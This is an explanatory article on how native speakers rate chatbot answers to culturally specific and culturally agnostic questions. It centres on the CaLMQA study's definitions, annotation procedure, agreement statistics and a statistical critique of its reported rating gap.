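# How native speakers rate chatbot answers to culturally specific and culturally agnostic questions

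## What makes a question culturally specific, and how people judge an answer

Researchers who test chatbots in many languages often sort their questions into two groups. Culturally specific questions, such as "Why was the first king of Burundi called Ntare (Lion)?", have a meaning or correct answer that depends on a particular culture or region. Culturally agnostic questions, such as "Why is smoking bad for the heart?", have the same meaning and correct answer across many cultures. The researchers put both kinds to a chatbot and ask native speakers to judge the replies.

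Comparing answers to the two kinds of question helps to separate weak command of a language from missing knowledge of a culture. Suppose a chatbot explains smoking and heart disease well in Kirundi, the main language of Burundi, but gives a wrong account of the king's name. Its Kirundi is evidently good enough for a medical explanation, so it more likely lacks information about Burundi. If both answers are garbled, the problem is more likely the language. A test made only of questions translated from English can rarely show this difference, because the translated questions keep the subjects of the English originals. *CaLMQA* (Arora, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) gives the Ntare question, in Kirundi, as an example of what can be collected without translation. Its questions come from web forums in the larger languages and from native speakers hired to write them in languages such as Kirundi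 and Fijian.

Sorting the questions is harder than the two examples suggest. *Conceptual Cultural Index* (2026) notes that earlier work on language models has rarely defined culture explicitly, and that people who label sentences often disagree about which ones are culturally specific.

### Four definitions

An earlier version of *CaLMQA* (Arora, Karpinska and colleagues, 2024) called a question culturally specific if only people from the cultures associated with its language would ask it, or if they would be more likely than others to ask it. For eleven widely used languages, including English, crowdworkers and the researchers picked such questions from community forums. For twelve low-resource languages (languages with little digital text and few language tools), native speakers wrote the questions. They were told to write questions that people in the region were more likely to ask and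 that had an objective answer, and the researchers reviewed what they submitted. Nobody counted how often people elsewhere ask the same questions, so "more likely" rested on the judgement of whoever chose the question.

This criterion usefully reflects what people want to know. But it fits awkwardly with the 2024 text's description of agnostic questions as ones a person can answer without culturally specific knowledge. Because the criterion concerns the asker and the description concerns the answer, a question can easily fit both.

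The definition in the 2025 version no longer mentions the asker. Arora and colleagues count a question as culturally specific if it refers to a concept unique to one or a few cultures, or if its answer differs with the cultural or regional context. Agnostic questions have a consistent meaning and answer across many cultures, so the two categories are nearly opposites. The Ntare question is culturally specific because of the concept it refers to, even though a Burundian and a Brazilian should get the same explanation of the name.

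Answers can also vary for reasons that have little to do with custom or belief. Roh, Ju and Lee (2025), in *XLQA*, translated 3,000 English questions into seven other languages and looked for cases where the correct answer changed. One of the questions is how long the Twin Towers took to build. In English and Arabic, the name means the World Trade Center, which took eleven years. A Korean reader thinks of the LG Twin Towers, which took four years, and a Chinese reader thinks of a complex in Tianjin, which took six. GPT-4.1 drafted the local answers from web sources, and three people checked each apparent conflict. Roh and colleagues classed roughly three quarters of the questions as sensitive to locale, counting a question if the answer conflicted in even one language. That share is surprisingly large for ordinary trivia, which suggests that testing for different answers picks up questions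 that are merely ambiguous as well as cultural ones.

Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, looked instead at what a person must know in order to answer. Their material was MMLU, a widely used English multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and their term for a culturally specific question is "culturally sensitive". Annotators marked whether a correct answer depended on any of these:

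- cultural knowledge, such as the beliefs, customs or art of a group;
- regional knowledge, such as the landmarks or environment of a place;
- knowledge of a dialect of English, such as its slang.

At least three people reviewed each question, and a tag counted if at least half of them applied it. One tag of any type was enough to classify the question as culturally sensitive. A question's wording can matter as much as its subject. For example, Singh and colleagues regard the exam's questions on moral scenarios as sensitive because the instructions refer to moral standards in the US. Question writers for *CulturALL* (2026), a later set of test questions, followed a stricter rule. Each question had to require the relevant cultural knowledge to answer correctly, and the scenario around it could not reveal that knowledge.

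The fourth definition is a thought experiment from *Multilingual Question Answering Considering Language- and Culture-Specific Knowledge*, a Japanese conference paper by Zhang, Kosugi and colleagues from March 2026. A native speaker of a language other than English reads a question in the original, and a native English speaker reads a machine translation of it. The question is language- and culture-specific if the two give different answers, or if the English speaker cannot give a meaningful answer. In the paper's example of different answers, a guest smiles and shakes his head at a dinner invitation. An English speaker may take this as a refusal, while a Hindi speaker will probably take it as a yes. In its example of an unanswerable question, the reader has to choose which of five Japanese words for "I" sounds oldest. All five may be translated into English as the same pronoun.

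The pronoun question shows that this definition covers features of a language as well as features of a culture, as intended. Ignorance also complicates the definition. An English speaker who has never heard of Ntare cannot answer the question about him, but the same person may be unable to answer a question about tensor calculus, and many Kirundi speakers may not know the story of the name either. Zhang and colleagues use the two imagined speakers to frame the problem, but ran their experiments on an existing set of commonsense questions.

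### The layoffs question

The sample entries in the 2024 version of CaLMQA include an English question from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" that asks why the game development industry is laying off so many people. Arora and colleagues label the question culturally specific. The answer stored with it gives two causes: large companies have been buying studios, as Microsoft bought Activision Blizzard, and then cutting duplicated jobs; and loans have become expensive after a decade of low interest rates.

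The table applies the four definitions to this question and the two from the opening. All the verdicts except the authors' own label are inferred from the wording of each definition.

| What decides | Ntare | Smoking | Layoffs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is likely to ask (Arora and colleagues, 2024) | specific | agnostic | specific (the authors' label) |
| Unique concept, or an answer that varies (Arora and colleagues, 2025) | specific | agnostic | probably agnostic |
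| Knowledge required (Singh and colleagues) | specific | agnostic | probably agnostic |
| Answers from speakers of two languages (Zhang and colleagues) | specific | agnostic | probably agnostic |

Even the asker criterion only weakly supports the label. English-speaking players may well have been the most likely people to post this question on an English-language forum. But the same paper's list of languages gives English 1.5 billion speakers and a worldwide region, so "the cultures associated with English" excludes hardly anyone. Game studios also operate in many countries where people speak other languages.

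Neither video games nor layoffs are unique to a few cultures, so under the 2025 definition the question is culturally specific only if its answer varies between cultures. The asker wanted to know about the industry as a whole, and the stored answer names no country, which suggests that the answer does not vary. One could still argue that it does, since interest rates and employment law differ from country to country.

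A good answer requires some knowledge of finance and business news, neither of which is among the three types that Singh and colleagues listed under the knowledge criterion. An annotator might still tick "North America" because the companies in the news are American. The answer clearly depends on the date, because the explanation fits 2023 and would make no sense for 2013. Singh and colleagues recorded dependence on time separately, and it did not make a question culturally sensitive.

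Researchers disagree about whether specialist knowledge counts as cultural. The annotation rules of *C-Mining* (2026), which apply to single terms rather than whole questions, give a score of zero to technical jargon that is difficult because it comes from a profession such as medicine or law. Terms about acquisitions and venture capital would presumably also score zero. *CulturALL*, however, lists regulations and domain-specific knowledge as cultural knowledge.

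The two-speaker test starts with a question in a language other than English, so applying it to the layoffs question means reversing it and giving a Korean speaker a translation. The Korean and the American would probably offer much the same causes. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) uses a related test that doesn't depend on the question's original language. A language model sorts questions by whether they presuppose a particular country, culture, institution or identity. The layoffs question presupposes none, so it would go into the group that people of any background can answer.

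So the label depends almost entirely on who asks. The agnostic questions in the 2024 version also came from "Explain Like I'm Five" and were chosen to be short and free of jargon. A different reader could have put a trimmed version of the layoffs question among them. One example can't show how many such questions are in the culturally specific group, but if there are many, a chatbot with good general information will do well on them, and the group's average will make questions like the one about Ntare look easier than they are.

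### Rating, ranking and comparing answers

In direct rating, an annotator reads one answer and scores it by itself on a fixed scale. The native speakers who judged answers for Arora and colleagues (2024) used five grades: excellent, good, average, poor and unusable. *Beyond Factual QA* (Bhalerao, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studied mentoring advice in four languages. Three native or fluent speakers per language scored how far they agreed with statements about each question and answer, for example that the answer is easy to understand. The study adopted a scale of 1 to 5 after pilot runs in which a three-point scale missed differences in quality and produced less agreement among annotators. The weakness of direct rating is that annotators differ in strictness, so one may rate an answer "good" and another rate the same answer "average". If a study has only one annotator for a language, a low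 average may mean that the answers were poor or that the annotator was strict.

In a ranking, annotators put several answers to the same question in order. In a pairwise comparison, they see two answers and pick the better one or call a tie. A ranking of three answers contains three pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of ten contains 45. Both methods largely remove the effect of an annotator's strictness, because a harsh judge and a lenient one may well prefer the same answer. But neither method records how good the answers are. Picking the better of two bad answers about Ntare produces the same data as picking the better of two excellent answers about smoking. Comparisons can therefore show that one chatbot beats another on culturally specific questions, but showing that answers to such questions are worse than answers to agnostic ones requires ratings or another absolute measure, such as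 a count of errors.

Annotators often work with a reference answer, which the researchers accept as correct and show them as a guide. It helps most when the annotator does not know the subject. It can mislead them when the question has several right answers and the reference gives only one. A Korean annotator with "eleven years" as the reference would have reason to mark down a correct answer about the LG Twin Towers. The risk is greater when a program does the marking. Under exact match, one of the two scores that Roh and colleagues used, an answer earns a point only if it is identical to a reference.

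An automated judge is a language model that scores answers in place of a person. Researchers give it the question, the answer and the criteria, sometimes with a reference answer, and it returns a score or a preference. It costs far less than a native speaker and can work through thousands of answers, but researchers have to test whether its scores resemble a native speaker's. Bhalerao and colleagues ran nine automated judges alongside their human annotators and found large differences among the judges. Researchers also use language models before there are any answers to score. Roh and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4.1 to decide whether each translated question still had its original meaning.

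### Measuring agreement between annotators

When several people label the same questions or score the same answers, researchers check how often they agree. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which annotators gave the same label. It can overstate how consistently people judge, because some agreement happens by chance. Two people who tossed coins to label questions would agree on about half of them.

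Fleiss' kappa, which works for any fixed number of annotators, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of annotator pairs who gave the same label, averaged over all items. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each label's overall share. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and negative values mean less agreement than chance. Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For two labels, the estimate is twice the product of their overall shares.

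The two statistics can differ widely when nearly all the labels are the same. For example, two annotators might agree on the labels for 92 of the 100 questions in each set below. Half of all the labels are "specific" in the balanced set, compared with 95% in the lopsided set.

| | Both "specific" | Both "agnostic" | Split | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
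| Balanced set | 46 | 46 | 8 | 92% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Lopsided set | 91 | 1 | 8 | 92% | 0.16 | 0.91 |

For the lopsided set, chance agreement under Fleiss' formula is 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905. The annotators' observed agreement was 0.92, which is 0.015 above chance out of a possible 0.095, so kappa is 0.16. Under AC1, chance agreement is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.095, and the result is 0.91. AC1 assumes that people guess only on hard items, and that very lopsided labels suggest there were few of those.

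The low kappa for the lopsided set is justified. The two annotators labelled nine questions "agnostic" between them, but agreed on only one of those. They agree that most of the questions are culturally specific, but there is almost no evidence that they can recognise one that isn't.

In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) had three professional annotators label 100 questions from Danish citizenship and residence tests, which concern Denmark. Of the 300 labels, 277 were "culturally sensitive". All three annotators agreed on 84 questions and two of the three agreed on the other 16, which gives a pairwise agreement of 89.3%. Because most labels were the same, chance agreement under Fleiss' formula is 85.8%, so kappa is only 0.25, while AC1 is 0.88. The 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from slightly below zero to 0.51, so the estimate is very imprecise.

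When people score answers on a scale, a measure of agreement should treat a 4 and a 5 as closer than a 1 and a 5. Gwet's AC2 extends AC1 to do this by giving partial credit for near misses. Krippendorff's alpha can do the same, and it also works when the number of annotators varies from item to item. Singh and colleagues used it with between three and ten people on each question. Bhalerao and colleagues preferred AC2 because alpha can mislead when the scores bunch at one end of the scale, which is common when people rate the output of AI systems. Even by that measure, their annotators agreed only moderately. AC2 was about 0.4 on most of the qualities they scored, and it ranged from 0.26 in Hindi to 0.67 in Romanian.

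## Native speakers rate long answers in five languages: the CaLMQA study

The question about King Ntare comes from CaLMQA, a set of questions in 23 languages that call for answers of a paragraph or more. In 2024 Arora and colleagues had native speakers of five of those languages rate 300 chatbot answers. The speakers rated answers to culturally specific questions lower than answers to culturally agnostic ones. The researchers presented a much larger version of CaLMQA at the July 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The ratings and most of the collection details below come from the 2024 version.

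### Questions from forums and from hired writers

For eleven widely used languages, Arora and colleagues took questions that people had already posted on public forums. They first paid crowdworkers whose native language was not English $10 each to suggest forums in their own languages. Each forum had to have a large community, a wide range of topics, at least 500 good questions with answers, and culturally specific questions that did not appear on English websites. The 51 responses produced only four usable sites, partly because good questions on some of the others were too rare to be worth collecting. The researchers found the remaining sites themselves. Their final list of 13 includes Zhihu for Chinese, Naver for Korean and Gutefrage for German.

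Workers who were native speakers then searched the forums for questions and earned $0.65 to $1.33 per question. For some languages, the researchers searched themselves. A question had to be culturally specific and objective, need a long answer, make sense without pictures or links, and be something a native speaker would ask. Each worker read these rules, took a test on them and submitted five trial questions. For most of the test, the worker marked each sample question as suitable or ticked every reason it was unsuitable. One researcher reviewed everything the workers collected and asked them to clarify or replace questions where necessary. This produced 923 questions with answers and cost $1,427.

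Some of the forum questions are practical. One Hungarian asked how to mix the paint colour of army helmets from the era of Miklós Horthy, who governed Hungary from 1920 to 1944. The stored reply suggests a standard greenish brown. It adds that a paint shop can mix the colour by machine, and that the original helmets varied in colour anyway.

The twelve low-resource languages have too little material online for this method. They are Afar, Balochi, Faroese, Fijian, Hiligaynon, Kirundi, Papiamento, Pashto, Samoan, Tongan, Tswana and Wolof. Arora and colleagues looked for languages that researchers had rarely studied and for which they could find at least one native speaker who knew English. They hired 29 such speakers, one to three per language, through the freelancing site Upwork. They asked each speaker to write up to 25 questions, with English translations, that needed an answer of at least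 three or four sentences. One Fijian question asks why nurses from the outer islands want to work on Viti Levu, the country's largest island.

The hired writers produced 548 questions for $833. The number per language depended on how many writers were available, so there are 75 questions each in Fijian and Pashto but only ten each in Papiamento and Tongan. The researchers bought reference answers only for the 53 Kirundi questions, at $2 per answer, because buying them in all twelve languages would have cost too much.

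Forum questions average 254 bytes, while commissioned questions average 75. People on forums tend to describe their situation before asking, and nobody told the hired writers to add context. Bytes are a rough measure of length across scripts, since a Hindi or Japanese character takes three bytes and an English letter takes one. But the gap is also large between languages that use the Latin alphabet, such as German, with forum questions averaging 305 bytes, and Kirundi, with commissioned questions averaging 65.

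The topics differ too. Arora and colleagues used a GPT-4 model to sort the questions into a dozen categories, after two of the researchers had tested the categories on 25 questions. In ten of the twelve low-resource languages, the largest category was religion, beliefs, customs and traditions. The researchers think this probably results from how they collected the questions. That seems plausible, because a person asked to write a question specific to their region may well think of customs first, whereas a forum user usually wants to find out something particular.

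### The agnostic questions

For comparison, Arora and colleagues hand-picked 51 culturally agnostic questions of similar complexity from the English forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Many are about science or health. The set includes questions about what causes sleep paralysis, how scientists know the temperature of the Earth's core, and why software needs so many updates.

OpenAI's chatbot model GPT-4 Turbo translated these questions into 19 languages. For Balochi, Fijian and Kirundi, the researchers instead paid people who had written specific questions in those languages to do the translation, at $30 per language. Every language therefore has the same 51 agnostic questions but its own specific questions.

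The table covers the full question sets for the five languages in the rating experiment. Lengths are averages in bytes, so they can be compared within a language but not between Hindi and the others.

| Language | Source of specific questions | Number of specific questions | Length, specific | Length, agnostic | Translator of agnostic questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | Reddit | 78 | 276 | 67 | none needed |
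| German | Gutefrage | 96 | 305 | 82 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Hindi | Let's Diskuss | 91 | 122 | 184 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Fijian | hired writers | 75 | 75 | 93 | paid workers |
| Kirundi | hired writers | 53 | 65 | 88 | paid workers |

In English and German, the specific questions are roughly four times as long as the agnostic ones. In the other three languages they are shorter. So a chatbot answering a specific question in German usually had a lot of background to work with, while in Kirundi it had only one or two short sentences.

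### From 1,471 questions to 51,700

The 2024 version contained 1,471 culturally specific questions. By the time of the ACL meeting, Arora and colleagues had increased the number to 51,700, about 35 times as many, without changing the number of languages. They report using a program to collect questions from forums and hiring native speakers for languages such as Fijian and Kirundi. Most of the growth probably came from the forums, since commissioning 50,000 questions at the 2024 price of about $1.50 each would have cost around $75,000.

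### How the annotators judged an answer

In 2024, Arora and colleagues asked seven chatbots the questions without further instructions, because they thought people normally look for information this way. They set the models to pick the most likely next piece of text at each step, which removes most of the random variation between attempts.

Software could detect answers that were in the wrong language or repeated themselves, but it could not determine whether an answer was correct. Arora and colleagues rejected measures that count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, because these do not match people's preferences when the answers are long. They also rejected the newer fact-checking programs, which worked only on English text. They therefore needed people to judge correctness, and the cost limited them to five languages and three chatbots.

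The chatbots were Claude 3 Opus from Anthropic, GPT-4 Turbo, and Mixtral 8x22B from the French company Mistral AI. Mixtral, an open-weight model that anyone could download and run, had passed the software checks more often than the study's other two open-weight models. All three chatbots date from the first half of 2024, and their developers have since replaced them.

Each language had one annotator, a native speaker who had also helped to collect the questions. Each annotator judged 60 answers, three to each of ten culturally specific and ten culturally agnostic questions. The researchers recruited the German and Hindi annotators through the crowdwork site Prolific and the Fijian and Kirundi annotators through Upwork. One of the researchers judged the English answers.

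The annotators chose the ten culturally specific questions themselves, based on which ones they were confident of answering accurately. They also saw a reference answer if there was one. There were none for Fijian, so the Fijian annotator had to rely on personal knowledge. The ten culturally agnostic questions were the same in all five languages, and the researchers supplied a list in English of the main points of a good answer.

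The three answers to a question appeared in random order. For each one, the annotator:

1. checked whether it was in the right language;
2. marked mistakes in the text, including mistakes of fact and grammar, as minor or major;
3. judged its factual accuracy;
4. noted any significant omissions;
5. commented on its overall quality;
6. rated it excellent, good, average, poor or unusable.

The marking in the second step was mainly meant to help the annotators see an answer's problems before they judged it. After rating all three answers, the annotators ranked them from best to worst and explained the order in their own words.

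Each question took 20 to 40 minutes, so the full set took roughly seven to thirteen hours. The annotators from Prolific and Upwork received $158 each, and the whole evaluation cost about $720, including Upwork's fees.

The comparison between culturally specific and culturally agnostic questions is based on the ratings. The rankings help compare the chatbots, and the written explanations give some idea of what the annotators valued.

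### Results for the three chatbots

GPT-4 Turbo did best and Mixtral did by far the worst. The experiment included 100 answers from each chatbot, so the percentages are also numbers of answers.

| Chatbot | Highest rating | Lowest rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59% | 5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43% | 8% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 15% | 38% |

Arora and colleagues tested these differences with a cumulative link mixed model, a form of regression for ordered grades. It does not assume that the step from "poor" to "average" is as large as the step from "good" to "excellent". In its usual form, with k standing for any grade except the highest, the model is:

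log-odds of a rating above grade k = effect of the chatbot + leniency of the annotator − threshold for grade k

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and log-odds are their logarithm. Four thresholds separate the five grades, and the regression estimates them from the ratings along with its other parameters. The leniency term keeps a generous annotator from distorting the comparison between chatbots. But because each language had only one annotator, the researchers made no claims about which languages the chatbots handled best.

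By this analysis, a Mixtral answer had an 88% chance of a lower rating than a Claude 3 Opus answer and a 94% chance of a lower rating than a GPT-4 Turbo answer. If the chatbots were equally good, differences this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand such experiments (p < 0.001 for both).

The 2024 text also gives a Claude 3 Opus answer a 30% chance of a *lower* rating than a GPT-4 Turbo answer, which is almost certainly a slip for "higher". As written, this would make Claude 3 Opus the better of the two, but it received fewer of the highest ratings and more of the lowest than GPT-4 Turbo.

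The other two percentages support this reading. A chance of 88% equals odds of about 7.3 to 1, and 94% equals about 15.7 to 1. Under the formula above, the odds that a Claude 3 Opus answer has a lower rating than a GPT-4 Turbo answer are 15.7 divided by 7.3, or about 2.1 to 1, which is a 68% chance. That leaves about a 32% chance of a higher rating, which is close to the printed figure, allowing for rounding.

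### Lower ratings for culturally specific questions

Arora and colleagues then fitted the same kind of regression with the type of question in place of the chatbot. Across all three chatbots and all five languages, an answer to a culturally agnostic question had a 67% chance of a higher rating than an answer to a culturally specific one (p < 0.001).

The difference was larger for Claude 3 Opus, which received the highest rating for 56% of its answers to agnostic questions (28 of 50) but only 32% of its answers to specific ones (16 of 50). The combined 44% is one percentage point above the overall figure in the paper. In a further regression that included both the chatbot and the type of question, its answers to specific questions had an 80% chance of a lower rating than its answers to agnostic ones. Claude 3 Opus wrote both sets of answers in the same five languages, so a poor command of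 those languages can hardly explain the whole drop.

Arora and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo was ahead of Claude 3 Opus on culturally specific questions, but they found no statistically significant difference between the two on culturally agnostic ones. With 50 answers from each chatbot, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference on the agnostic questions. Even so, someone choosing between the two in 2024 for translated general-knowledge questions would have had little reason to prefer either, while a user asking about life in Fiji or Burundi might have been better off with GPT-4 Turbo.

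### Omissions and factual problems

Arora and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each recorded feature of the answers to find out what made the annotators give a low rating. They compared the regressions by marginal R², the share of the variation in ratings that the feature explains by itself, without the differences between annotators. Marginal R² was 0.740 for omissions and 0.560 for factual problems.

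These shares add up to more than 1, so they must overlap and do not measure separate contributions. Many answers with factual problems presumably also left out important things. The order of the tasks may also have strengthened both links, because an annotator who has just noted that an answer leaves out something significant is unlikely to call it excellent.

It makes sense that omissions mattered so much in long answers. One question was how to play Teen Patti, an Indian card game. An answer could accurately describe the deal and the value of each hand, but a beginner still couldn't play if it left out the betting. One annotator praised GPT-4 Turbo's answer because it "explains all the points needed to understand how to play the game 'Teen Patti'".

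Arora and colleagues sorted the reasons annotators gave for ranking an answer first, and an annotator could give several. Annotators cited good content, which includes completeness, for 51% of GPT-4 Turbo's first places. On agnostic questions alone, they cited it for 48% of GPT-4 Turbo's first places and 32% of Claude 3 Opus's. So the annotators valued somewhat different things in the two chatbots' answers, even on the questions where the ratings were close.

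Fluency and clarity may also have affected the ratings. But comments on these qualities, like those on helpfulness, were optional, and the annotators made too few for the researchers to test for an effect.

### Wrong dates, names and events

In their comments, annotators pointed out 12 errors about dates, events or entities (named things such as people and organisations), all in answers to culturally specific questions. One annotator objected to the date given for Nifty, an Indian share index, writing in part, "Nifty was launched in 1995 but it was actually launched in 1996."

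If such errors were equally likely in both groups and independent of one another, the chance that all 12 would fall in the specific group would be 0.5¹², or 1 in 4,096. The errors were probably not independent, because three chatbots answered each question and a single answer can contain several wrong dates, but the split is still too uneven to attribute to chance.

Arora and colleagues suggest that the subjects of the questions explain the difference in errors. Many culturally specific questions are about history or religion, where dates and names often matter, while many agnostic questions are about health. An explanation of why smoking is bad for the heart may contain no dates to get wrong. Showing that the chatbots were less reliable about cultural facts would require dividing the errors in each group of answers by the number of dates, names and events in that group.

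These errors also account for little of the difference in ratings. They affected at most 12 of the 150 answers to specific questions. Claude 3 Opus alone, which produced only 50 of those answers, received 12 fewer top ratings on specific questions than on agnostic ones.

### Factual errors in the 2025 version

For the larger version of CaLMQA, Arora and colleagues evaluated the factuality and relevance of answers, as well as basic faults such as replying in the wrong language. They found more factual errors in answers to culturally specific questions than in answers to culturally agnostic ones, which points in the same direction as the 2024 ratings. The error count is a second kind of evidence because it does not depend on what an annotator means by "good" or "average".

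However, the agreement covers only part of what the annotators judged. In 2024, omissions predicted the ratings better than factual problems did, and an answer with no factual errors can still leave out most of what the reader needs. A relevance score might not reveal this either, since an answer can be on topic but incomplete. The definition of a specific question had also changed by 2025, so the two versions compare somewhat different groups of questions. The question about layoffs in the games industry, for example, counted as specific in 2024 but probably would not under the newer definition.

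## What the CaLMQA rating gap does and does not show

The regression by Arora and colleagues implies at most about a 62% chance that an answer to a culturally agnostic question gets a higher rating than an answer to a culturally specific one. The 67% chance they published comes from a conversion that calculates a slightly different probability.

### What the 67% means

The regression assumes that every answer has a hidden quality score, which the four thresholds cut into five grades. The score has three parts:

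hidden score = effect of question type + leniency of the annotator + random variation

The leniency term works only if the annotator is equally lenient with both kinds of question. The random part follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than a normal distribution.

Arora and colleagues estimate the effect of an agnostic question as a log-odds difference of 0.726 (standard error 0.219), which gives an odds ratio of e^0.726, or 2.07. For any grade, the odds that an annotator rates an answer above it are about twice as high when the question is agnostic as when it is specific. Dividing 2.07 by 3.07 gives 67.4%, which is evidently the published figure. The same conversion turns the coefficient for Claude 3 Opus, 1.356, into the published 80%.

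If an answer to a culturally specific question has an even chance of being rated above "average", an answer to a culturally agnostic question has a 67% chance. It is harder to predict whether one answer will be rated higher than another, because both ratings vary, whereas the "average" threshold is fixed.

To find that chance, write θ for the odds ratio. Take a specific answer at random, and let q be the share of specific answers that would outscore it with the same annotator. The odds that another specific answer beats it are q/(1 − q), so the odds for an agnostic answer are θq/(1 − q), which is a probability of θq/(1 − q + θq). Since q is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the overall chance is the average over that range:

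∫₀¹ θq/(1 − q + θq) dq = θ(θ − 1 − ln θ)/(θ − 1)²

For θ = 2.07, this chance is 61.9%. The 95% confidence interval for the coefficient, 0.30 to 1.16, corresponds to chances of 55% to 68%. For Claude 3 Opus, the chance is 71% instead of the published 80%.

An agnostic answer would get a higher grade than a specific one less than 62% of the time, because two answers with different hidden scores often get the same grade. For example, if an annotator spread the specific answers evenly over the five grades, an odds ratio of 2.07 would mean that an agnostic answer gets a higher grade than a specific one 51% of the time, the same grade 20% of the time and a lower grade 29% of the time.

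The introduction to the 2024 text describes agnostic answers as "twice more likely to receive higher ratings regardless of the generation model". The "twice" is the odds ratio. In the example of the fixed bar, the chance rises from 50% to 67%, which is only a third more. The rest of the sentence is also stronger than the evidence for the individual chatbots:

| Chatbot | Gap in log-odds | Standard error | p-value after correction |
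| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.356 | 0.396 | 0.009 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.738 | 0.436 | 1.000 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.640 | 0.383 | 1.000 |

The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. There were 15 comparisons, most of them unrelated to the gap. Without the correction, the p-values for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral would be about 0.09 and 0.10. All three chatbots did worse on culturally specific questions, and the regression gave no clear evidence that the size of the gap differs between them, but only Claude 3 Opus shows a clear gap by itself.

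### Ten agnostic questions

The 300 ratings come from 60 questions, because all five languages shared the same ten agnostic ones. Each specific question received three ratings and each agnostic question received 15. The regression has a term for the annotator but none for the question, so it treats the 15 ratings of answers to the question about smoking and the heart as 15 independent pieces of evidence about agnostic questions in general. If that question is unusually easy for chatbots, it will raise the agnostic ratings in every language.

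Psychologists have argued about this mistake for half a century. In *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Clark (1973) criticised researchers who treated the people in an experiment as a sample but the words as the whole language. For example, an experiment might find that people read 20 particular nouns faster than 20 particular verbs. Testing more people makes the result more certain for those 40 words but reveals little about other nouns and verbs.

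Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) wrote in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* that the critique had a profound effect on how researchers analysed such experiments. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated tests that allow for variation among people or among items, but not both. In extreme cases, these tests produced false positives at ten or more times the intended rate.

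*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) applies similar reasoning to language models, treating test questions as random draws from an unlimited population. In the paper's comparisons on two popular tests, standard errors that allow for related questions were sometimes more than three times as large as ordinary ones.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter for CaLMQA. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring the cultural values of language models, gives the standard formula for the design effect, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance of an average:

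design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of ratings per question, and ρ is the correlation between ratings of answers to the same question. The design effect is 1 + 14ρ for the agnostic questions and 1 + 2ρ for the specific ones. Because each group has 150 ratings, the variance of the difference between their mean ratings is multiplied by the average of the two design effects, 1 + 8ρ, and the standard error is multiplied by √(1 + 8ρ).

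| ρ | Standard error multiplied by | Approximate p-value for the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 1.34 | 0.014 |
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | 1.84 | 0.073 |

The gap stops being significant at the usual 5% level when ρ reaches about 0.23. The published regressions have no question term, so they give no estimate of ρ. It may well be low, because the three answers to each question come from chatbots of very different quality. But the table overstates significance when samples are small. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 groups for this type of analysis, and notes that with 11 to 20 groups, tests meant to have a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. CaLMQA has ten agnostic questions. The gap could easily remain significant in a proper analysis, but p < 0.001 overstates the evidence for it.

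The remedy is to add a term for each question's difficulty and treat the questions, like the annotators, as a sample. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) recommends this for comparing chatbots. Its example compares six models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and the method changed which claims about their ranking were believable.

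Arora and colleagues write that 100 questions at first seemed few but proved enough to find statistically significant results, and that a larger sample might reveal more. But they reach 100 by counting each agnostic question five times. And a significant result doesn't show that there were enough questions if the test ignores the differences between them.

### Other differences between the two groups

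The small number of questions makes the gap uncertain but does not bias it in either direction. Several other features of the design could have widened or narrowed it.

The annotators chose culturally specific questions that they were confident of answering, which probably narrowed the gap. Evidence for this comes from *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025), a collection of culturally specific questions in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese. Native speakers said they could answer 71% of the Chinese questions, 74% of the Arabic and 63% of the Japanese without looking anything up, but the shares varied greatly by subject. Arabic speakers said they could answer all the questions about social norms but only 20% of those about language, proverbs and slang. All six larger chatbots in the study also got their lowest Arabic scores on that subject. If the CaLMQA annotators avoided questions they found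 hard, they probably removed many that chatbots find hard too. Their choices may also have widened the gap, though by less, since people notice more mistakes in a subject they know well.

For agnostic questions, annotators had a list of main points as a reference, but for specific questions in English, German and Hindi, they had answers from forum users. These could be long, averaging 3,619 bytes in Hindi and 1,169 in German. An annotator comparing a chatbot's answer with a long, detailed post will probably find more missing than one checking it against a few main points. This would widen the rating gap, especially because omissions were closely linked to low ratings.

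If annotators have no reference answers for the culturally specific questions, as in Fijian, they may miss errors, which would tend to narrow the rating gap. Fijian is also the only language where the annotator found fewer problems in specific answers than in agnostic ones. Each number in the table is out of 30 because it combines the three chatbots' answers.

| Language | Reference for specific questions | No factual problems, specific | No factual problems, agnostic | No omissions, specific | No omissions, agnostic |
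| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | forum answer | 25 | 27 | 18 | 23 |
| German | forum answer | 24 | 29 | 13 | 18 |
| Hindi | forum answer | 15 | 26 | 20 | 24 |
| Kirundi | commissioned answer | 0 | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| Fijian | none | 20 | 16 | 17 | 13 |

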